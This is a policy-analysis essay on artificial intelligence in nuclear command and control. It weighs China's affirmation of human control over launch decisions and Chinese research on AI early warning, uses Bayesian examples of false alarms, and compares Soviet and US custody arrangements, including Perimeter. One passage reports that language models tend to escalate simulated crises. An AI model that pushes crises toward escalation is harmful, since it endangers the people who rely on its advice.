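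Its absence does not show that Xi has changed his mind. Russia objects to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them, so Putin may have opposed it. Trump may have opposed it too, since he rejected global regulation of AI that same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The four-point declaration also covers oil supplies and the International Criminal Court, and may simply list what the three governments could agree on quickly.

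Better evidence for Bessent's claim may come soon. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A sentence on military AI in both countries' accounts would support the claim much more strongly than another American description.

### What the statements are worth

The Lima sentence is weak evidence that China means to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. China would have been willing to agree to it even if it were secretly considering an automatic launch system, because refusing would have drawn attention and nobody could check whether it complied.

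A hypothetical example shows how small the effect is. Suppose an analyst was already 95 percent sure, before Lima, that China would never let a machine order a nuclear strike. Suppose also that China had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to the sentence if it was sincere and an 80 percent chance if it was not. The affirmation should then raise the analyst's confidence only to about 95.5 percent. Nearly all of that confidence would still rest on other evidence, such as the commission's long record of keeping launch authority to itself.

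Nobody has reported a Chinese plan to let a machine order a launch, so the promise did not require China to give up anything it was known to want. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The United States has come somewhat closer to a formal commitment. In the 2025 defense authorization act, Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear orders. China has published no comparable law.

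China's no-first-use pledge is also unenforceable, but outsiders can compare it with things they can see, such as how many missiles appear to carry warheads. Human control has few visible signs, because satellites can't photograph the software in a command center or a leader deciding whether to believe it. To verify it, a foreign inspector would need access to some of China's most secret systems, and could learn how to attack them in the process.

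The greatest limitation of the Lima affirmation is that it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under pressure may have to choose from a menu of responses written by an algorithm. Xi could approve the first item on such a menu because of a false warning and still, on any ordinary reading, have complied with the affirmation.

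The affirmation plausibly still matters, though more to people inside China than to those outside. Engineers or officers who proposed a device that could launch missiles by itself would now be contradicting a position that the Foreign Ministry has published in Xi's name. After the purges since 2023, few would want to do that. Cautious officials can also quote the affirmation against such a proposal, and ambitious officials who support it would have to explain why.

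The effect of the commitment to human control depends on what subordinates think it requires. They could satisfy it by leaving one human approval at the end of an otherwise automatic process. Nor does it bind Xi, who could reverse it with an order that outsiders wouldn't see. But each repetition makes a reversal more embarrassing, and he has been repeating the general idea. The 2024 readout attributed the commitment to "the two Presidents". In September and November 2026, China presented human control of AI as its own position, and in November also as Xi's personal appeal to Trump.

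The affirmation has also survived a change of US president, which Sullivan could not promise. The Trump administration restated the American commitment in May 2026, and Lonergan thinks China's September readout echoes the Lima affirmation. She suggests judging the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other. They have no enforcement or verification, and they would not slow either country's development of AI. By that standard, a vague sentence can be useful if it gives officials a reason to meet and ask what the other side means.

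As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. The September agreement created a forum where they could, but its announced subjects are AI's risks and benefits in general, and neither government has said that nuclear command is on the agenda.

### Proposals to define and verify human control

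Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) treated the affirmation as a starting point for managing the risks of AI in nuclear command. The following spring, SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) proposed that governments work out what level and degree of human control they require and set clear red lines. That October, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) still found limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of "human control".

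Chinese and American experts have been working on vocabulary for longer than their presidents have. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and a center at Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the participants decided that each side should write its own glossary so that the other could see exactly what it meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported in October 2025 that they had not finished a common glossary. It also found that the Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the Americans did not use the term. Chinese evasion therefore does not fully explain the missing definition.

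In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contained proposals from two participants in that dialogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack could not tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

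Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously. He also called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, warning that without one, both countries could use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang takes part in a dialogue that helps inform official talks, but neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

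Sisson's idea fills a gap in the Lima sentence, which does not stop one country's software from blinding the other's warning network. A leader whose screens suddenly went dark might conclude that an attack had begun and act on that belief, even with humans making the whole decision.

A shared definition would add to the Lima statement only if it covered the conditions under which a person decides. For example, the two governments could agree that a leader controls the decision only if at least two independent kinds of sensor support the warning, the officers who present it can explain it without relying on the software's conclusion, and there is time to question them. China could probably meet this standard for a retaliatory strike ordered hours after an attack, but would struggle to meet it for an early-warning counterstrike against a missile fired from a nearby submarine. American leaders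 would face the same short warning times, which may be one reason neither country has rushed to define the term.

Verification has received less attention. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that Trump and Xi bring other nuclear powers into the agreement and tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. Full verification seems out of reach for the reasons given above, but more modest measures might still help. The two militaries could tell each other which steps of a launch require a person, or publish the relevant parts of their regulations, and each could then compare what the other disclosed with its own intelligence. This would be a bigger change for China, which does not publish its launch regulations at all.

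Perry World House is more hopeful than most about reaching an agreement. It argues that AI in nuclear systems may be an easier subject to agree on than either AI or nuclear weapons in general. It also thinks people exaggerate the objection that the technology changes too fast for diplomacy, because diplomacy only has to keep pace with militaries, which absorb the technology slowly. If this is right, an agreement reached in 2027 would still apply to systems that Chinese and American officers were only learning to use.

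Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to an intrusion, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first government could then use the hotline to explain that the operation was an accident, or that it was still finding out what had happened.

The American and Chinese militaries already have a crisis line, but its record is poor. Chinese officials did not answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes this kind of silence to a hierarchy in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Reserving important decisions for top leaders makes an unauthorized Chinese launch unlikely, but it would also slow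 any explanation of a Chinese accident. A duty officer in Beijing who knew that a program had malfunctioned might have to wait for permission to say so, while American leaders had minutes to decide what the malfunction meant.

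## Chinese research on AI in nuclear warning and command

The Lima sentence leaves China free to use AI in the systems its leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. Chinese specialists have discussed this use since at least 2018, and many favor it, though they are much warier of fully automated retaliation. It is harder to learn what AI China's armed forces have installed. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that China and the United States are both opaque about AI's role in nuclear command.

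### From maintenance to missile guidance

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) surveys where AI might fit into China's nuclear forces, drawing largely on technical journals, contracts and press reports. It includes some systems that are in service and others that AI could plausibly improve.

Maintenance is the use of AI furthest from a launch decision. Most open Chinese writing on AI and nuclear technology is about civilian power stations, where software can monitor equipment and predict faults. The academy that designs China's warheads has published research on deep learning for simulating debris from very fast collisions. Similar methods might help scientists maintain aging warheads, but the published research is on general problems. There is no public evidence of AI in Base 67's depots.

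China uses AI to analyze satellite images. In 2022 it equipped a commercial satellite, Jilin-1, with software that reportedly identified small objects with 95 percent precision. Another AI-equipped satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman that year. These satellites photograph ships and land and do not watch for missile launches. If "precision" has its technical meaning, one in twenty of Jilin-1's identifications was wrong. That error rate would be too high for nuclear warning, though it is tolerable in a search for ships.

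The known system closest to nuclear warning is a "distributed early warning detection big data platform", which engineers at a radar institute in Nanjing described in a Chinese journal in 2025. It collects launch alerts, missile tracks and target identifications from existing sensors and combines them for military headquarters. According to The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), the engineers said the armed forces had tested and deployed a prototype. Asia Times instead describes the platform as a plan outlined in an academic paper.

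The passages The Star quotes from the paper suggest that the platform is a working but unfinished prototype, tested at several points in the warning network. The newspaper says the platform can follow a thousand missiles at once, but the quoted passage refers to a thousand data-processing tasks. The platform mainly moves and combines data. The engineers said the data would be used to train AI, so the platform is not yet evidence that China has fielded an AI that decides whether the country is under attack.

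The public evidence on attack assessment itself consists of research papers. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that military-affiliated researchers use neural networks to merge several sensors' measurements of a missile into a single identification. Researchers linked to a missile test site at Korla proposed a way to make that identification faster and more automatic. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms from infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

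Software that suggests responses is closer still to the launch decision. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for programs to forecast political tension from news and social media, and at least one was for a tool to help commanders plan a response to major events. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers could not tell which requests led to working products, and their data do not include classified projects.

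Using software to recommend nuclear responses is still a proposal in the open literature, and the evidence above does not show that China has such software. A June 2025 survey for the Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese scholars who expect AI to give commanders options for responding to nuclear and other threats.

Language models would be a risky source of such options. Saalman reports that Chinese military researchers connected an experimental system to two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. Studies outside China have found that language models tend to escalate simulated crises, possibly because their training data contain more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. A commander who chose from a model's list might never see the more cautious options.

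AI that guides a missile after launch does not affect the decision to fire it. Saalman suggests in her summary that China has already put AI into the DF-26 and its hypersonic gliders, but in her main text she mostly says that AI could help these weapons hit moving ships or evade defenses. Chinese researchers have published work on guiding groups of hypersonic vehicles. Saalman found that Chinese discussions of AI do not feature the navy's submarine-launched missiles.

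### The case for AI in warning

Chinese supporters often present AI as a remedy for false alarms. Commanders in a crisis could receive more data than they can read, and software could screen it quickly, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, leaving leaders more time to think. Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that more reliable detection would make misjudgment less likely. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, of Tsinghua University, had made the related point in 2018 that when nuclear rivals distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information.

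The other main argument concerns the survival of a smaller nuclear force. Chen and Zhu worried that AI would help the United States find China's mobile missile launchers. They wrote that doubt about China's ability to retaliate would be enough to weaken deterrence, even if the United States could not find every launcher. A country with that fear has a reason to want earlier warning, so that it can move or launch its missiles in time. Other Chinese analysts doubt the premise, pointing out that drones with conventional explosives cannot do much to hardened silos and that launchers in mountain caves are hard to hunt.

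This fear may explain why Chinese engineers seem to try harder to prevent false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack, than false positives, in which it reports an attack that isn't happening. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, calls for rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force research official for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. It is unclear which measures he removed.

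### The case against

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and emphasize human intervention in nuclear command. They fear errors that nobody can predict or explain, rushed decisions, and escalation based on data that an enemy has corrupted.

An enemy could corrupt the data by contaminating the examples a model learns from, so that the model later misclassifies its inputs. The enemy could also work out which signs the model weighs most heavily and deliberately hide or display them, as a 2021 PLA Daily article warned. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology have also discussed faked recordings of leaders reaching another country's intelligence service during a crisis.

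Opaque reasoning is also a problem, even when no enemy is involved. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, argued in 2025 that if leaders cannot see how an AI system in nuclear control works, they may doubt its conclusions in an emergency. That doubt could keep them from acting on a false alarm, but it could also make them ignore a correct warning.

The 2021 PLA Daily article also addressed the leadership's loss of control, using nuclear false alarms in 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system. They expect China to rely on better technology to prevent false alarms rather than on political or regulatory safeguards, because those could slow its response.

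These writers are wary of AI but do not oppose its military use. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) warn that AI in American weapons could encourage a nuclear first strike and speed up an arms race. They recommend international rules, but also that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled fighting capability. Jiang later proposed red lines on AI in nuclear decisions, and seems to consider them compatible with a much larger role for AI elsewhere in the armed forces.

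### How often an alarm would be false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a satellite detects 100 events a year that are unusual enough to be classified as attack or not by a classifier, a program that sorts signals into categories, and the chance of a real nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Before the classifier produces a result, the chance that a particular event is an attack is then 1 in 100,000.

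The classifier in this example is excellent. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes a harmless event for an attack only once in 1,000 times. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is real once the classifier has reported one. It divides the probability of a correct report by the probability of any report, correct or false:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

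The system would produce one false alarm every ten years and, on average, one correct report every thousand years, so about 99 percent of its attack reports would be false. Officers might serve for most of a decade without seeing a mistake and come to trust the system completely.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. The table keeps the classifier the same and changes only that.

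| Chance that the event is an attack, before the report | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

The last row might describe a war over Taiwan in which American forces had already struck Chinese bases. The report would then probably be correct, but leaders who launched in response to it would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The real risk could be higher, because a war would also produce more confusing signals and more attempts at deception.

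Focusing on false negatives makes the problem worse. Suppose engineers adjusted the classifier to miss one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and it then mistook one harmless event in 100 for an attack. In peacetime, it would raise a false alarm every year, and about 99.9 percent of its attack reports would be false.

A high confidence score does not solve this problem. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the classifier partly on simulations and test launches. If half the training examples were attacks, 99.9 percent of the classifier's attack reports would be correct in training, but only about 1 percent would be correct in the peacetime example. Engineers can correct for the difference, but only by estimating how likely a real attack is, which is largely a political judgment. The shortage of good training data, which one Chinese observer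 has complained about, makes the other numbers uncertain too.

### Two sensors or one verdict

The best technical protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with a second kind of sensor, as the United States does. If a radar had the same error rates as the satellite system and its mistakes were independent, a warning from both would be false 9 percent of the time in peacetime, compared with 99 percent for a warning from the satellites alone.

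That improvement almost disappears if the two sensors tend to make the same mistake. If the radar wrongly confirmed half of the satellite system's false alarms, perhaps because one faulty program processed both sets of data, about 98 percent of the joint reports would be false.

Richter and Tom worry that Chinese research on data fusion could undermine this protection. Fusion combines measurements from several sensors into a single assessment, so officers may no longer be able to tell which sensors saw the missile. But fusion can also reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if one fails, and a well-designed program could show each sensor's result beside the combined assessment. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule, though they think China probably lacks one.

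The tension between speed and certainty also exists in American doctrine, which Shanahan quotes as requiring warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring".

### Accepting or rejecting a report

Suppose the classifier indicates an attack, an officer passes the report to Xi, and he has a few minutes to approve or reject a launch. He clearly has the authority to decide and can stop a launch. Whether he controls the decision in any fuller sense depends on what information he has that the software lacks.

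If the leader always approves, the classifier has in effect made the decision, and if he always refuses, the warning system is useless for an early-warning counterstrike. To do better, he has to use what he knows without access to the sensor data, such as whether China is in a crisis, what the American president told him last week and whether an attack would make sense. As the table shows, such knowledge can change the chance of a false alarm from 99 percent to 9 percent. So a leader who can only accept or reject still has meaningful influence, provided he understands that the software's confidence score may not include what he knows.

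In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed this one. Petrov could not order a launch, but he decided what to tell his superiors, and he was willing to report a malfunction.

AI could weaken each of these protections. A combined assessment might not show that the radar had detected nothing. The software might allow for small attacks and assign a high score anyway. An officer who disagreed would have to explain to his superiors why he trusted his own judgment over a system that had worked for years. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on decision support could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

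A leader's political knowledge could also come partly from software. If programs like those in the Chinese military's requests for bids indicated that American behavior pointed to war, Xi would find the missile warning more believable. The two assessments would look independent, but both might depend on the same deceptive data or the same mistaken assumption about American intentions, in which case he would be using one system's error to confirm another's.

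Perry World House argues that AI's military effects depend more on organizations than on what any single model can do. The same classifier could be fairly safe in a command center where officers routinely challenge it and show leaders the separate sensor readings, but it would be much more dangerous where officers are rewarded for speed. With only a minute or two to decide, even a good organization could do little more than pass on the classifier's result, and a leader could veto the launch but not really check the grounds for it.

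### How well the literature reflects policy

Published papers provide little evidence of what China's leaders have decided. The Rocket Force does not publish its warning procedures, and an engineer who knew them could not describe them in a journal. University scholars can write more freely but may know little about China's actual systems. Saalman notes that much of their work examines American programs and draws on Western research. Chinese warnings about AI may therefore repeat an international debate or be intended to criticize Washington, without describing any concern inside the Rocket Force.

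The Chinese literature is also smaller than the number of surveys suggests. Saalman and Yuan both cite Chen and Zhu, Zhang Dongdong, and Lu Chuanying. The 2021 PLA Daily article appears in both Jamestown surveys and in Yuan's. When several Western studies report the same Chinese view, they may be relying on the same few articles.

A request for bids is good evidence that a military unit wanted a product, because the unit was prepared to pay for it. A technical paper shows that researchers could work on a problem and that censors allowed them to publish. A PLA Daily article opposing automated retaliation has passed through the military's own editors, so that view is at least acceptable within the armed forces. None of these publications shows what the commission has approved.

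Richter and Tom infer from the lack of published political safeguards that China prefers technical ones. But engineering journals would be expected to discuss algorithms, while rules about who must confirm a warning would probably be secret. The surveys are therefore better evidence that China is interested in AI for warning than that it lacks human checks on it.

Richter and Tom also say they would change their minds if they found evidence that fused results only advise officers, that separate programs assess each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders are discussing false alarms more. The first two could already be true without outsiders knowing.

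## Whether distrust of officers implies distrust of machines

Leaders who don't trust an officer with a nuclear launch might still trust a machine with one, because a machine lacks several of the qualities that make leaders distrust officers. China's warhead custody therefore doesn't by itself show how its leaders view machines. The Soviet Union once guarded its warheads much as China does, yet it later built a partly automated system for retaliating after its leaders were dead.

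### Feaver's explanation of assertive control

Feaver set out his theory in the journal article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, reasoning from general principles because reliable information about the newer nuclear states was scarce. The two most important pressures in his account are time and the relationship between political leaders and the armed forces. A state that could lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes has a reason to let commanders fire without waiting for orders. Leaders who trust their officers can risk giving them usable weapons, while leaders who fear a coup or a rogue general keep control themselves.

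For decades both pressures favored assertive control in China, which planned to delay retaliation and kept soldiers out of nuclear decisions. Silos and early-warning satellites now add time pressure, and the purges give little sign that Xi trusts his generals more than his predecessors did. A leader with little time and unreliable officers has nobody suitable to delegate to, and might see a machine as a solution because it is fast and isn't an officer. Feaver thinks removing people from the launch sequence would be foolhardy, but his theory does not predict that leaders will agree, because it explains when they trust officers and does not address what they would do if they had an alternative.

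Later work has the same gap. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) explains command arrangements by the presence of a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, the severity of domestic threats to the regime, and the autonomy of military organizations. Its evidence comes from India, Pakistan and Britain. A nearby enemy is a reason to delegate to anything that can fire quickly, human or machine. A domestic threat is a reason to treat officers and programs differently, since a program cannot seize power. Military autonomy is harder to apply to machines, because soldiers would probably run the program.

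### Two opposite predictions

Leaders who delegate power face what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent may want something different from the leader, who cannot watch the agent closely enough to be sure. A general with authority to launch nuclear weapons might do so in a panic, or threaten to do so in a struggle over who runs the country.

A leader who mainly fears losing control should refuse to delegate nuclear launch decisions to machines as well as to generals. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, makes this case in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. He argues that leaders want the final say in a crisis partly so that they can still back out, and that a leader who left nuclear use to software would have "thrown out the steering wheel".

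A leader who mainly fears his officers should prefer machines, because a program has no ambitions or faction and cannot join a coup. Horowitz also makes this case. He worries more about autocracies than democracies because autocrats do not trust their people and can gain by cutting them out of the chain of command, and he cites Xi's consolidation of power over the military. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had already suggested that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

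Based on government announcements, Horowitz thinks the desire for control has prevailed so far. That is a reasonable reading, but announcements are weak evidence of what governments would do in secret.

The case for preferring machines also has a weakness, because automation replaces launch crews with other agents: engineers, technicians and the people who supply the data. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. A leader who turned to software because his generals told him what he wanted to hear could get results that were biased in the same way.

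Unlike older automation, an AI system that learns from data can behave in ways its designers never intended, which makes it a little more like an agent with aims of its own. A faulty program could also fail on every launcher at once, whereas a disloyal commander controls only his own missiles. And a program will carry out an order that looks wrong, where an officer might hesitate. A leader who fears mutiny may see that as an advantage, but it also removes a chance to catch an order he gives by mistake.

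The two predictions conflict less than they appear to. The fear of losing control concerns who decides to launch, while the wish to cut out unreliable people concerns how many people handle the order afterwards. A leader could satisfy both by making the decision himself and automating every step after it. China's automated command network already does some of this. The predictions conflict when the leader cannot decide because he is dead, out of contact or out of time. For those cases, he must choose in advance whether an officer or a machine could order a launch, or whether there would be no launch.

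### Fear of a disarming strike

Horowitz and colleagues also give a reason to automate that is unrelated to loyalty. States that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike have the most to gain from faster warning, automated launch procedures and uncrewed weapons that can patrol for long periods, while states that feel secure don't need to take the added risk. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still considers confidence in the ability to retaliate fundamental, though he concedes that it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

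The argument fits China's worries. In the interview, Horowitz says that China and Russia have feared an American strike on their leaders for decades. He adds that if conventional weapons become fast and accurate enough, perhaps only the United States will feel secure. But China's history is evidence against the argument, because its leaders kept strict control even when their force was most vulnerable. They may have lacked the technology to automate launch decisions, but they could have delegated those decisions to officers.

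### A toy model of delegation

A simple model shows how the same leader could reject officers and accept a machine, or reject both. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- *a* is the yearly chance of an attack that disables the leadership.
- *f* is the chance that the country then fails to retaliate.
- *w* is the yearly chance of a wrongful launch.
- *F* is the loss from failing to retaliate.
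- *W* is the loss from a wrongful launch.

The subscript 1 means without a delegate and 2 means with one. The expected yearly loss is *af*₁*F* + *w*₁*W* without a delegate and *af*₂*F* + *w*₂*W* with one. Delegating therefore pays when

*a*(*f*₁ − *f*₂)*F* > (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*W*

Suppose the chance of a disabling attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a delegate would cut the chance of failing to retaliate after one from 50 percent to 10 percent. If a wrongful launch is as bad as a failure to retaliate, delegating is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 2,500 to the yearly risk of a wrongful launch. If a wrongful launch is ten times as bad, the limit is 1 in 25,000. The table shows how the limit changes with the other numbers.

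| Case | *a* | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Limit if *W* = *F* | Limit if *W* = 10*F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| More secure force | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Less secure force | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

The second and third rows summarize Horowitz's argument about insecure forces. The last row gives a reason a government might build a system that it switches on only in a crisis, although false alarms would probably also be more common then.

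Suppose the leader believes officers with launch authority would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and a machine would add 1 in 10,000. In the starting case with equal losses, he rejects the officers and accepts the machine. If he thinks a wrongful launch is ten times worse, he rejects both. He distrusts officers equally in both cases, so an outsider cannot infer his view of machines from that distrust alone.

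The higher value for *W* seems more realistic because a wrongful launch could start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have occurred. A country that fails to retaliate has already been attacked, and launching would not undo the attack. However, the model leaves out deterrence, and *a* might fall if an enemy knew about the delegate.

Nobody could show that a real system met such limits. Engineers would need about 7,500 years of operation without a wrongful launch to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 2,500. They can run simulations instead, but only of situations they have thought of. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet designers nonetheless wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If they meant an asteroid a kilometer wide, which hits the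 Earth roughly every 500,000 years, their standard was 20 times stricter than the 1-in-25,000 limit.

### Soviet custody of warheads

In the first decade of the Soviet arsenal, the industry that made nuclear weapons also stored and assembled them, and would release them to the military only when necessary. In 1958 a new organization, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, took over the job. Its units kept the warheads in separate depots, and the early long-range missiles stood on duty without them. If an order came, the directorate's staff would bring the warheads out and fit them to the missiles. China's Base 67 does much the same job today.

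The KGB's role is less certain. A CIA report (1963) relayed a source's claim that the KGB guarded the depots and escorted warheads by rail directly to the units receiving them. This fits Podvig's account if the KGB provided security while the directorate handled the weapons. If the source was right, Soviet leaders had a separate political police force guarding warheads that the defense ministry maintained, which is a stronger sign of distrust than anything known about Base 67.

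Distrust was only one reason for this arrangement. Podvig attributes the early centralization to the complexity of the weapons, which came in parts that only specialists could assemble.

The Soviet Union stopped keeping warheads separate from missile crews for practical reasons. Ships could not collect warheads at sea, so their crews took custody when they carried nuclear weapons. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union built silo missiles that could stay ready to fire. Warhead specialists fitted the warheads and handed the armed missiles to the crews. Soviet leaders gave up separate storage for these missiles when they acquired the kind of silos China has been building since 2020.

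Soviet leaders kept central control. Podvig writes that in peacetime the launch system physically could not carry out a launch order until the top leadership sent a "preliminary command" connecting it. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

The Soviet early-warning system also helped to restrain the leader. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that nobody could issue a launch order until the system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would have had to tell the central command post to create the signal by hand. The military leadership could therefore prevent the leader from starting a nuclear war on his own authority. Soviet designers were willing to let a machine block a launch before they considered letting one start a launch.

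### Perimeter

Centralized command left the Soviet Union vulnerable to an attack that killed the few people who could order retaliation. In response, it built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s and is often called the Dead Hand in the West.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes how retaliation could go ahead without the leader. A command center could order a launch with its own codes if three conditions held:

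1. Its equipment confirmed that it had lost contact with the leader.
2. Detectors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The leader had authorized this kind of retaliation in advance, probably early in the crisis.

Perimeter could deliver the launch order if normal communications had failed. Special rockets would take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

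The evidence for the rockets is good. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first was a Perimeter rocket and that its signal had launched the second, a long-range missile. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

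Sources disagree about who, or what, would have sent the order to the rockets. Every detailed account includes people, but the accounts differ over how much those people could decide. In Blair's version, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic once the General Staff had activated the system. Horowitz and colleagues, relying largely on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a program that waited between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt, then passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Some of the former officials said the Soviet Union had never put a dead-hand system into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic one.

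ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* reports that Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, said it was not totally automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 magazine article, describes a single man in a bunker with a launch button.

The best single piece of evidence is a 1985 Soviet document quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official responsible for the defense industry, complains that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Belyakov would hardly have complained if such a system existed, and he was well placed to know. His complaint does not rule out a later change, but Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea never won enough support and that the Soviet system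 never operated this way. He also says that outsiders do not know how much freedom the people at the reserve command post had.

Blair's sources may have been describing an earlier design. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was for the rockets to launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived in time. Planners rejected this partly because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun.

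Soviet leaders distrusted their officers enough to keep warheads from them for years. They later let radio signals launch missiles without any action by the crews, which is consistent with a preference for machines. But they would not let a machine make the decision, because they feared losing control of it. Although they distrusted officers in general, they apparently left the final decision in an extreme case to a few officers in a bunker, who needed no further permission from Moscow.

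Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. Horowitz and colleagues report that its purpose was to take pressure off Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books* excerpt, a former colonel praises Perimeter for relieving politicians of responsibility. In the toy model, such a delegate lowers *w* as well as *f*, because the leader is less likely to launch by mistake.

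This purpose explains why the Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about Perimeter. Belyakov instead wanted a system whose activation Moscow would announce to the enemy. A threat of automatic retaliation is hard to make credible, since an enemy cannot see what the software will do. China's public commitment to human control suggests that it does not want to deter anyone with such a threat. The commitment is much weaker evidence that China has no secret system meant to reassure its own leaders.

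### The United States

The United States also began with its warheads outside military custody. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, it had about 1,000 nuclear bombs, and a civilian agency held all but a few dozen, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000 weapons and the military controlled 90 percent of them. The United States has since kept many warheads on missiles ready to launch.

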